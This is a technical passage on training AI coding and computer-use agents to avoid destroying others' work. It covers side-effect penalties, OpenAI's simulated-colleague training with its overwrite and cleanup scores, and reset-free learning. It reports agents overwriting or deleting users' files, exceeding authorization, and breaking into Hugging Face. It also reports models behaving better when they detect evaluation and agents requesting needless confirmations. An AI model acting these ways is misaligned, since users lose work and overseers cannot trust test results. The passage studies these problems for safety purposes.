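Code alone did worse than the combination because it sometimes rejected correct work when the simulated service malfunctioned. These benchmarks measure completed tasks, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents did less damage. The language model also adds some noise. When GPT-5.1 judged each of 100 rollouts five times, its verdicts were inconsistent for about 9 per cent of them.

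An environment can simulate a detailed world without scoring the state in which the agent leaves it. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model as a support agent for a fictional computer shop with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. Training raised the success rate on new tasks from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent. Each rollout had its own container, which tracked every change, but the reward came from a language model that graded the agent's final response against a list of criteria. If the agent gave a correct answer but also refunded the wrong order, the refund would lower the reward only if one of the criteria covered it.

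### Scoring the actions as well

A final-state check doesn't show whether the agent asked before deleting something or read the existing data before changing it. To check that, the verifier has to read the log of the agent's actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) does this without a separate test for each task. In its simulated office, each tool has a declaration of which records it touches and whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. The verifier derives three rules from these declarations. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat an action if that would create a duplicate, and must read a record before changing it.

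The last rule would reward the careful agent in the colleague's repository for running `git status`. The duplicate rule would catch the second payment request in AppWorld.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples that followed the rules, using supervised learning instead of rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop whose tools it had never used. The model's caution transferred less well than its ability to complete tasks. It tended to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, and lost much of the habit when the tools were new. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

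This result weakens the case for training agents to be cautious. It comes from small models and one training method, and larger models may generalize better. But a developer can't assume that an agent that learned to protect calendar entries will also protect database tables.

### Penalties that need no list of damage

Before language-model agents existed, researchers looked for a penalty that would cover any side effect in any environment. Two of the best-known proposals compare the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

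Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. Let $s_t$ be the current state and $s'_t$ the state that inaction would have produced by the same time. Let $\rho(x; y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediately. The penalty is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

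The sum adds up how much harder each possible state $s$ has become to reach. In the running example, the penalty would be small if `git reset --hard` discarded only files that Git can restore from a commit. It would be larger if the command discarded the colleague's uncommitted edits, because every state that contains them would become much harder to reach.

Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It considers a set of other goals that the agent might have had. $Q_i(s, a)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing:

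$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

The agent is penalized for any change in its ability to achieve those goals, including an increase, which discourages it from gathering power that the task doesn't need. If one of the goals were to finish the colleague's feature, the agent would be penalized for a reset that destroyed the half-written code.

Both groups tested their ideas in grid worlds, small simulations in which the agent moves from square to square. In one, a box blocks the shortest route to the goal, and pushing it along that route wedges it permanently in a corner. An ordinary agent did this, while agents with either penalty took a longer route that left the box movable. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals could produce this caution.

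Neither formula appears in the training rewards described above. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, work on side effects in language-model agents has mostly concerned evaluation. One obstacle is the number of states. A grid world may have a few hundred, but nobody can list all those of a file system, let alone estimate how easily an agent could reach each one. The comparison with inaction would be easier, because a platform that can duplicate a container could leave one copy idle and compare the two at the end.

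### Idle agents, harmless changes and late damage

An agent can avoid every penalty for damage by doing nothing, and a heavy enough penalty makes this attractive. Suppose the developer of the repository task raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 5. The four rewards are then 1, −4, 0 and 0, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.92. The destructive success gets an advantage of −1.69, as intended. But the two failures now get +0.39 each, because their reward of 0 is above the mean, so the update reinforces the rollout that tried one wrong repair and stopped. In this group, that happens whenever $\lambda$ is greater than 2.

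A developer can look for this effect by mixing tasks the agent should complete with tasks it should refuse. Malay and colleagues included 30 impossible tasks, each with about 10 checks that the agent had left no side effects. GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting scored highest on these, at 53.9 per cent, but completed only 21.9 per cent of tasks overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall result, 37.4 per cent, and scored 50 per cent on the impossible tasks. An agent that changed nothing would pass the side-effect checks and fail almost everything else, so either score alone is not very informative.

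Harmless changes cause a different problem. Running a program's tests often creates caches and log files, and a verifier that compares the whole folder would count them as damage. An agent that loses points for them may learn to stop running tests. Developers can exclude such files, as Abrich excludes record numbers and timestamps from his definition of an effect, but real damage to anything they exclude can go unnoticed. It can also be hard to decide which changes to count as damage. If the bug is on a line that the colleague changed, a good repair may have to change it again, and a verifier that requires every edited line to survive would penalize the agent.

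Some damage appears only after the verifier has run. Suppose the agent's repair writes a log entry every time somebody opens a page. The tests pass and the colleague's files are intact, but three weeks later the server's disk is full. In a real company, one change can also set off others. *World of Workflows* (2026) simulates business software in which hidden rules alter further records after an agent's action, often without the agent seeing the changes. If such a rule runs overnight, the rollout ends before the rule takes effect.

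A full comparison can sometimes catch the cause of harm before the harm occurs. If the agent deletes a script that the team runs only on Fridays, the comparison shows the missing file immediately. The log entry is harder to catch because it is part of a change the agent was supposed to make. To find it, the developer would have to keep the container, simulate three weeks of use and only then assign the reward.

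All of these verifiers also depend on knowing in advance what the untouched parts of the environment should look like. That is simple while only the agent is making changes, but a saved list of the colleague's edits goes out of date as soon as the colleague resumes work.

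## Training with a simulated colleague who edits the same files

A verifier can keep an accurate record of a colleague's edits if the training environment makes those edits itself. OpenAI's "user model" makes this possible by simulating a colleague who makes conflicting edits. The agent earns a reward for leaving those edits in place.

OpenAI introduced this training after finding that its coding models were more destructive when they encountered users' edits. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described the method in November 2025, and OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore at least the third model OpenAI trained this way, which matters when comparing its scores with those of earlier models.

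### An edit in the middle of a rollout

OpenAI explains the method in two sentences and gives no example. A rollout might go like this:

1. The agent runs a failing test, reads `prices.py` and rewrites the function that adds up an order.
2. The user model adds a discount rule to the same function, and the harness records the lines it changed.
3. The agent runs the test again and gets an error that its own edit can't explain.
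4. The agent either types `git restore prices.py`, which discards the uncommitted edits in that file, or runs `git diff` to see what has changed.
5. When the agent stops, the verifier runs the test and checks whether the discount rule is still there.

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because `git diff` shows which lines have changed but not who changed them. The agent has to compare the file with its record of what it wrote, which it may no longer have in a long task. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to continue past its context limit through compaction, which condenses the earlier part of the task. If the condensed version contains only "rewrote the price function", the agent can't tell its own lines from the colleague's.

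OpenAI describes the reward as positive reinforcement. This sounds gentler than a penalty for reverting the edits, but under group relative policy optimization the two are equivalent. Let $P_i$ be 1 if the colleague's edits survive rollout $i$ and 0 if they don't, and let $\beta$ be the size of the bonus. Since $P_i = 1 - D_i$, where $D_i$ marks the damage,

$$R_i = T_i + \beta P_i = (T_i - \beta D_i) + \beta$$

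The extra $\beta$ at the end raises every reward in the group equally, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. In the four attempts at the colleague's repository, a bonus of 1 gives the careful success an advantage of +1.73 and the other three rollouts −0.58, as a penalty of 1 did. The bonus has the same weakness as the penalty, since a bonus above 2 would reinforce the rollout that gave up. OpenAI hasn't published its formula or the size of its bonus.

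A simulated colleague also makes the comparison between rollouts depend partly on luck. If the user model responds to what the agent has just done, each rollout in a group gets different edits. The colleague might rewrite the function one agent is repairing, but only add a comment at the top of another agent's file, so that the second agent earns the bonus without any effort. A developer could make the same edit in every rollout, but that edit would often fall outside the part of the file the agent had changed and cause no conflict.

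### What the simulated colleague adds

In an ordinary training container, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A simulated colleague adds a second source of change:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action and $u_t$ is the colleague's. The agent can't choose $u_t$ and may not notice it until something breaks. This reproduces two of the four differences between training containers and live systems: some of the files belong to someone else, and they can change at any moment.

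Adding a simulated colleague doesn't make the shared files persist. The platform can still delete the container and the discount rule in it at the end of the rollout, and nobody needs the rule afterward. Suppose the agent leaves the rule in `prices.py` but changes another file so that the program never calls it. A verifier that looks for the colleague's lines would still give the bonus. A real colleague would discover the problem when a customer complained about the price.

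The simulation also differs from the case of the programmer who went home with uncommitted edits on the development server, because those edits were there before the agent started. When a file changes during a rollout, the agent can compare it with what it read earlier, and often has an unexpected error to investigate. Edits made before the rollout are already in the first version the agent reads, so nothing looks out of place unless it runs `git status`. An agent could learn to notice changes made while it works and still treat everything it finds at the start as its own. OpenAI's remark that GPT-5.5 sometimes acted as though pre-existing work was its own fits this pattern, although that model did well on the company's test for overwriting.

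### Scores before and after

OpenAI built a test to measure whether the training made models better at preserving a user's changes and avoiding destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports scores of 76 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 88 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex, which means the failure rate fell by half.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2-Codex also trained with a user model that made conflicting edits, so that comparison isn't between a model with the training and one without it. The longer series gives a better idea of what may have caused the improvement.

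| Model | Overwrite avoidance | What OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 75% | Simulated colleague |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 76% | Simulated colleague |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 88% | Simulated colleague and extra prompting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 86% | Further training on cleaning up |
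| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 90% | Further training on cleaning up |

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 5 percentage points higher. The score had risen by 4 points between the two models before that. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had a newer underlying model and was trained in compaction, so the 5 points may not all come from training with the simulated colleague.

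The largest increase, 12 points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI describes the same training as before, but it also added instructions to Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later confirmed that it had evaluated earlier models with similar additional prompting, though it didn't list which ones. Some of the increase may therefore come from a few lines of instructions that any developer could write. The training may also have improved, perhaps with more rollouts or better simulated edits. The simplest way to separate the two effects would be to compare the same model's scores with and without the instructions, but OpenAI hasn't published that comparison.

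OpenAI doesn't give the number of test tasks either. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of tasks per model at which the difference just reaches the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The rise from 76 to 88 per cent is probably real, since it takes about 77 tasks to distinguish a difference that large from chance. It would take about 14,000 tasks to do the same for the rise from 75 to 76 per cent, so it's safer to treat those two models as equal.

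### GPT-5.6 without the cautious instructions

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 family to avoid overwrites while working more autonomously, without relying on extra prompting for caution. The test contained user changes and data that OpenAI had inserted to cause conflicts. This time OpenAI published two scores, one for leaving the changes alone and one for doing so while solving the task.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and solved the task |
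|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the cautious instructions when it scored 88 per cent, so it is unclear whether Sol is less careful. If GPT-5.5 had them, the 5-point gap compares a model with the instructions to one without, and Sol may be just as careful as GPT-5.5 would be without them. If it didn't, the gap is a real decline, and removing the instructions barely affected GPT-5.5, which scored 90 per cent in April according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Even the drop from 90 to 88 per cent is hard to interpret, because OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from recent versions of its models and can vary slightly. By the formula above, a 5-point gap would also need about 380 tasks per model to be statistically significant, or fewer if the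 models succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks.

The second column of scores is useful because an agent that did nothing would get 100 per cent in the first. If OpenAI calculated both scores on the same tasks, we can divide the results into three groups by subtracting one score from the other.

| Model | Edits kept, task solved | Edits kept, task not solved | Edits overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
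| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 41% | 27% |

Sol and GPT-5.5 solved the same share of tasks without damage. In the remaining tasks, Sol more often overwrote the colleague's edits and less often left them alone without solving the task. We would expect this from a model that keeps trying where its predecessor would have stopped, and it agrees with OpenAI's view that persistence explains part of Sol's overstepping. The scores don't show whether Sol's overwrites led to working solutions. If they did, a reward based only on finishing the task would have favoured them.

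Most coding sessions contain no conflict, so the 83 and 88 per cent figures are not rates for ordinary use. If one session in 50 contains a conflict, and the agents handle it as well as they do in the test, Sol would overwrite somebody's work about once in 290 sessions and GPT-5.5 about once in 420. A team that runs a hundred sessions a day would lose some work about every three days with Sol and every four with GPT-5.5.

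### Cleaning up after a long task

OpenAI ran a second test, which suggests that the caution carries over much less well. At the end of a long task, a user may ask the agent to undo what it has done. The agent then has to remove its own changes and leave those made by users or other agents, which may have accumulated in the same folders for hours. OpenAI considers destructive actions especially common in this kind of work.

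| Model | Own changes perfectly reverted | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 57% |

GPT-5.3-Codex avoided overwriting a user's edits in 88 per cent of tasks in the first test, but preserved the user's work in 8 per cent in this one. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had easily beaten in the first test. Some drop was likely because OpenAI chose difficult cases from long rollouts, but a model with a general habit of protecting other people's work would be unlikely to score lower than its predecessor. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have learned how to handle a conflicting edit while repairing code, which did not help when it was told to remove things.

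For GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained agents directly for this situation. They had to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work that nobody had explicitly told them to protect. The share of cases with the user's work intact rose to 53 per cent, but the model reverted its own changes perfectly in only 18 per cent of cases. The two scores can differ because an agent that reverts nothing still preserves all of the user's work. GPT-5.5 improved mainly at reverting its own changes. Its score for perfect reversion nearly tripled, while its score for preserving the user's work rose by only 4 points.

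Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43 per cent of these difficult cases. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's section on accidental data destruction reports results only for overwriting and gives no new scores for cleanup. Yet one of the deletions that users reported in July 2026 from Sol, a model trained to avoid overwrites, happened during a cleanup task. OpenAI's own example of the deleted virtual machines also involved cleanup.

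Those cases also involved mistakes that training with a simulated colleague may not prevent. An agent that follows a rule against reverting other people's edits can still delete a home directory that it mistakes for a temporary one. To address this, the training would have to include directories that look temporary but aren't, or variables that still point to the original location. The caution of Kovalenko and Redchych's small models also transferred poorly to new tools, so developers may have to anticipate each situation and train caution for it separately.

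### The cost of asking too often

When an agent finds edits it can't explain, it can stop and ask, which is what OpenAI's extra instructions in Codex CLI were meant to make it do. Asking protects the edits but interrupts somebody, so an agent that asks about every changed line is of little use.

Suppose answering a question takes the user five minutes and a wrong guess would destroy eight hours of work. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is greater than 5/480, or about 1 per cent. But if the user has gone to bed, the agent would lose a night of work waiting for an answer, so it would often do better to save a copy of the unfamiliar lines, work around them and mention them in its final message.

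The GPT-5.4 system card includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a set of deceptive behaviours because OpenAI's earlier research had found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking. But OpenAI measured the behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the result doesn't show whether training with a simulated colleague makes coding agents ask for needless confirmation more often.

Another set of scores covers whether an agent asks for confirmation when it operates a computer, for instance before a purchase. All the models that OpenAI compared in July scored at least 98 per cent on financial transactions and on high-stakes messages, and between 91 and 94 per cent on general confirmations. These scores appear to measure whether the model asks when its policy requires it, so a model that asked before every click might do just as well. A habit of asking can also be limited to particular situations. GPT-5.3-Codex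 scored 99 per cent on financial transactions but preserved the user's work in 8 per cent of the difficult cleanups.

The overwrite test may not reveal some needless questions. If nobody answers during the test, an agent that stops to ask will probably be scored as having kept the edits but failed the task. That group makes up 39 per cent of Sol's results, but OpenAI doesn't say how many were questions and how many were failed repairs.

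A developer could use pairs of tasks to measure directly how often an agent asks unnecessary questions. In one version, the unfamiliar lines would belong to a colleague. In the other, they would be in files that the agent's own test run had generated, so asking would be pointless. A careful agent would ask more often in the first version, while a timid one would ask equally often in both.

Developers can also adjust how often an agent asks for confirmation without retraining it. Starting with GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained its models to follow a confirmation policy in their instructions instead of a single policy learned in training. OpenAI sets rules for high-risk actions, and developers can add their own. A team could require confirmation for its production systems and let the agent work freely in a test folder. This applies to computer use, but the same approach would work just as well for files.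 However, it depends on prompting, a dependence OpenAI was trying to remove from overwrite avoidance in GPT-5.6.

### Careful in the test, careless outside it

Training with a simulated colleague could also teach a model to recognise simulated colleagues. Real colleagues mostly edit other files, and their changes have some purpose. A simulated colleague is there to cause a conflict, so its edits may come at unusually inconvenient moments and serve no visible goal. The model could learn that restraint is rewarded when such edits appear, and it would then be less careful when they don't. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

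Another kind of safety training provides evidence of this. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from a user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the researchers showed that this awareness was itself reducing covert actions, which became more common when they made the model less aware. Nobody has published the same experiment for overwriting files.

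OpenAI's simulation of internal coding sessions offers some reassurance, because it predicted the increase in Sol's serious overstepping fairly well. The overwrite test may reflect real use less well, because OpenAI deliberately inserts the conflicts.

Logs of real sessions would avoid the problem because they would contain no artificial edits for the agent to recognise. A developer with users' permission could find every session in which a person saved a file while the agent was working, and check whether the person's lines were still there when the agent stopped. Some lines would disappear for good reasons, so someone would have to read a sample to estimate how many.

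OpenAI emphasizes realistic settings in testing GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. It tested the model in browsing and professional computer environments and found it significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI also gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they exceeded their authorization. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra in none.

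This is a large improvement, but on a different problem. An agent could stay within its authorized target and still destroy the colleague's edits, for example by running `git reset --hard` in the colleague's folder, where the user told it to work. A result of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. Zero failures in 100 independent cases, for instance, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

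### Simulated users with controls of their own

OpenAI's user model changes files, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it also answers questions. In Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, the simulated customer talks, but only the agent can change the database. In 2025, Barres and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, published a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can both talk and make changes.

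Its new tasks concern mobile phones. The agent can change the customer's account, and the customer can change settings on the phone. Suppose mobile data doesn't work because roaming is disabled on the account and the phone is in airplane mode. The agent has to enable roaming itself, then persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode and report what happens. Barres and colleagues found that agents did considerably worse when they had to work through the customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

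τ²-bench tests one skill that the shared development server also requires. Once someone else can act, the agent's earlier observations go out of date, and it has to check again or ask. But in τ²-bench the agent can't overwrite the customer's settings, because it has no tool that changes the phone, and the customer generally wants what the agent wants. On the development server, the agent and the colleague can write to the same line of the same file for different reasons. A high score on τ²-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent would leave the colleague's edits alone.

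Researchers have mostly used τ²-bench for testing, as Wang, Xu and colleagues did with the agents they trained in synthetic services. But Sierra has since added an interface for reinforcement learning and a separate set of training tasks. Meta's research platform is closer to a real workplace because scheduled and random events change the environment while the agent works. OpenAI's user model is probably still the clearest published example of training against conflicting edits to the same files.

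A developer could combine the two designs by having the simulated colleague both edit files and answer messages. The agent could then ask "Did you add the discount rule?" and get a useful reply, and the reward could favour questions that prevented damage over those that didn't. The verifier would need a more detailed log, because the colleague could change their mind in a message. If the colleague replied "Yes, but you can delete it", a verifier that checked for the discount rule at the end would penalize the agent for a deletion the colleague had allowed.

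## Training without resets and on live systems

A simulated colleague gives some of the files an owner, but the platform still deletes everything when the rollout ends. Developers who want an agent to deal with the results of its actions can keep a private simulation running between tasks, so that the agent starts its second task with the files and databases it left after the first. They can also put several agents into one simulation, where each works with the others' changes, or let the agent learn on real systems with real users.

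All of these make training more like the job, but each removes something that the usual training algorithms depend on.

### The table that a later rollout needed

Group-relative training compares several attempts at the same task, which is fair only if they start from the same state. Suppose the bug in the team's repository is a wrong price calculation, and the correct discount rates are in a database table. A developer runs four attempts one after another, restoring the code before each one to bring back the bug, but leaving the database as the previous attempt left it.

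In the first rollout, the agent copies the rates into the program, passes the test and drops the table, thinking it is leftover test data. In the second and third, it works carefully and would have found the same repair, but the rates are gone. In the fourth, it gives up early.

| Rollout | Reward, fresh database each time | Advantage | Reward, one lasting database | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
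| 1. Repairs the bug, drops the table | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2. Works carefully | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3. Works carefully | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4. Gives up | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

Without resets, the update reinforces the deletion three times as strongly as before. It also discourages the two careful rollouts, which did nothing wrong, exactly as much as the one that gave up. So a developer who stops resetting and changes nothing else may well train a more destructive agent.

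### Counting what happens afterwards

The obvious repair is to make each rollout answer for the ones that follow it. The developer gives the agent a chain of $K$ tasks in one lasting environment and scores rollout $k$ by its own reward plus all the later ones:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} R_j$$

To keep the comparison fair, the developer starts four chains from identical copies of the database. Suppose each chain has three tasks, the last two of which need the table, and the agent succeeds at both whenever the table exists.

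| First rollout in the chain | Rewards for the three tasks | Total | Advantage of the first rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| Destructive success | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| Careful failure | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain failure | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Now the update discourages the deletion, even though no verifier checked for a missing table. The main appeal of persistent state is that nobody has to decide in advance which changes count as damage, as they must for checks that compare databases after a rollout. A change is penalized if it makes later tasks fail.

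Only the first rollouts in these chains are comparable, though, because the databases differ by the second task. The developer could save a snapshot after every task and run four attempts from each one, but a chain of three tasks would then take 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rollouts.

The delay is a problem too. If every task took 17.4 minutes, the median life of a container on DeepSeek's platform, the first rollout in a chain of ten would wait almost three hours for its score. The score would also be noisy. Suppose ten tasks follow the deletion, the agent normally succeeds at half of them, and only one needs the deleted table. The deletion then lowers the expected number of later successes from 5 to 4.5, but chance typically moves the actual number up or down by about 1.6. Distinguishing the effect from chance by the usual 5 per cent test would take about 73 chains with the deletion and 73 without it,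 or some 1,600 rollouts, whereas a verifier that compared the databases would find the missing table after one rollout.

Chains also miss any damage that no later task depends on. For example, a colleague's notes in the next folder remain unprotected unless the developer writes a task that uses them.

### Several agents in one simulation

When several agents share a simulation, nobody has to script a colleague's edits. Each agent makes changes for a purpose, and those changes interfere with the other agents' work for the same reasons that people's changes do. This answers the objection that scripted colleagues' edits may be so obviously contrived to cause trouble that a model learns to recognise them.

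But blame becomes harder to assign. With $n$ agents, the next state depends on everybody's actions:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t^1, a_t^2, \dots, a_t^n)$$

If one agent's test fails, the cause may be its own edit, another agent's edit, or the order in which the two arrived. Two agents that run ten commands each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, so a second run with the same models and starting files may end differently. To find out what one agent contributed, a developer can restore the starting state, rerun the task with that agent idle, and compare the results. This takes one extra run per agent, or more if the results vary between runs.

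The agents also learn at the same time. If they are copies of one model, they may settle on conventions that work among themselves, such as announcing every hard reset in a shared file that they all read first. A human colleague wouldn't know to check that file. If every copy is equally careless about others' uncommitted edits, each may learn to commit its own work every few minutes. This protects the agents from each other, but a programmer who goes home without committing could still lose work.

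### Robots that have to clean up after themselves

Robotics researchers faced the problem of resets long before language-model agents existed, because they can't restore physical objects from a saved image. A person has to put the objects back after each attempt, and training stops in the meantime.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, proposed training two policies together. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return everything to the starting state. The reset policy can also veto the forward policy's actions. Let $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ be its estimate of how well it could restore the starting state after action $a$ in state $s$. The forward policy may take only the actions in

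$$\mathcal{E}^* = \{(s,a) : Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}\}$$

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failure, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that a reset would work, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest probability the developer will accept. When the forward policy proposes an action whose $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is below $Q_{\min}$, the reset policy takes over before the action happens. As the agent learns to recover from more situations, it is allowed into more of them. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed several times in a row.

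The method assumes that the task can be undone from at least one of the states that earn the full reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck, the agent needed half as many manual resets as one that was reset after every attempt, and eventually performed as well. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many, and learned to run better because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

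Eysenbach and colleagues also tested removing the resets from a task in which the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. Once the agent had caught the ball, it kept it in the cup and collected the reward, so it got no more practice at catching and never learned to do it from the ordinary starting position. A coding agent in a persistent repository has the same difficulty, since a bug it has fixed stays fixed and somebody has to keep supplying new ones.

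The veto would suit a coding agent well. No sequence of commands can restore uncommitted edits after `git reset --hard`, so a good reset policy would block the command until the agent had saved the edits elsewhere. The other half of the method, returning the environment to its starting state after each attempt, fits less well, because a team wants the agent to leave its repair in place. The method doesn't make learning safe either. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their experiments were all simulations, so these visits did no real damage, but on a team's server the first one could destroy a day's work.

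*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines learning without resets as a general problem and provides a set of test tasks. The environment starts once, and the agent must then continue from whatever state its actions leave. A robot learning to close a door must also learn to open it, or it can practise only once.

They separate two ways of judging such an agent, and an algorithm can usually optimize only one of them. In the deployment setting, training is just preparation, and what counts is how well the finished policy performs from a normal starting state. In the continuing setting, the agent is already at work while it learns, so what counts is its average reward over its whole life:

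$$\mathbb{C} = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The second measure only reflects damage that recurs or permanently lowers the agent's rewards, although it otherwise looks right for an agent on a shared server. Losing a colleague's edits lowers the total reward by a finite amount, which approaches zero when averaged over an ever longer life. An agent that destroys a month of somebody's work at the start and then behaves perfectly therefore gets the same score as one that never destroyed anything.

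Sharma and colleagues found that both standard algorithms and those designed for learning without resets did poorly on simulated robotics tasks as resets became rarer. Both kinds often got stuck in one part of the environment.

Resets can be made less frequent without being removed entirely. Their framework includes a probability $\epsilon$ that a step returns the environment to its starting state. Ordinary training resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, while a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps would correspond to a person stepping in every few hours or every few days. A developer of coding agents could choose an intermediate frequency, such as a fresh database after every fifth task. Some damage would then carry over between tasks, but one early mistake would not spoil a week of training.

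### Asking before the first mistake

If an agent has to cause damage before it can learn to avoid it, no amount of clever credit assignment makes live training safe. One way out is for the agent to get the information from somebody else. Plaut and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this mathematically. In each round, the agent faces a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $a_t$ or asks a mentor what to do. Let $\mu(x_t, a_t)$ be the chance that the action avoids a catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximize the product

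$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, a_t)$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds. A product is much less forgiving than the average in the continuing setting. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in every round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand of them.

In general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor questions at a constant rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to be learnable when mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm whose rate of questions falls towards zero while its performance approaches the mentor's. The proof of this second result assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations.

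The theorem depends heavily on the agent knowing when a situation is unfamiliar, which is often the hard part for software. A staging database and a production database may have the same tables and differ in one line of a settings file. If the PocketOS agent's own explanation is right, it guessed that it was dealing with the staging one. Kovalenko and Redchych's small models asked much less often when they met new tools, which is when asking matters most under the theory. The mentor must also be available to answer and know which files matter. Still, the theorem shows that an agent can in principle learn caution without destroying anything, though it will have to ask a lot of questions early on.

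### Real phones and imitation apps

Phones are good for comparing real systems with simulated ones, because much of an app's state sits on a company's servers, where no training platform can copy or reset it. Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*, designed a training recipe, PhoneBuddy, around this difficulty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recordings of phone use, then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of it further. One version trained only in real apps on physical phones. The other ran half its rollouts in real apps and half in mock apps, which are working Android programs the researchers rebuilt from records of how people use the originals.

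Mock apps can be reset, and a program can check their data to see whether a task is finished. The researchers couldn't see a real app's server, so they used language models instead. One model wrote a list of criteria for each task, and another checked the recorded screens against the list. A rollout earned the reward only if it met every criterion. Both versions trained for 50 updates. People then judged the results of 150 tasks on real phones, 50 of each kind. The researchers also ran the public benchmark AndroidWorld.

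| Tasks | Recordings only | Plus real apps | Plus real and mock apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one app | 34% | 54% | 62% |
| Across several apps | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| WeChat mini-apps | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| All 150 real-phone tasks | 36.7% | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| AndroidWorld | 60.3% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

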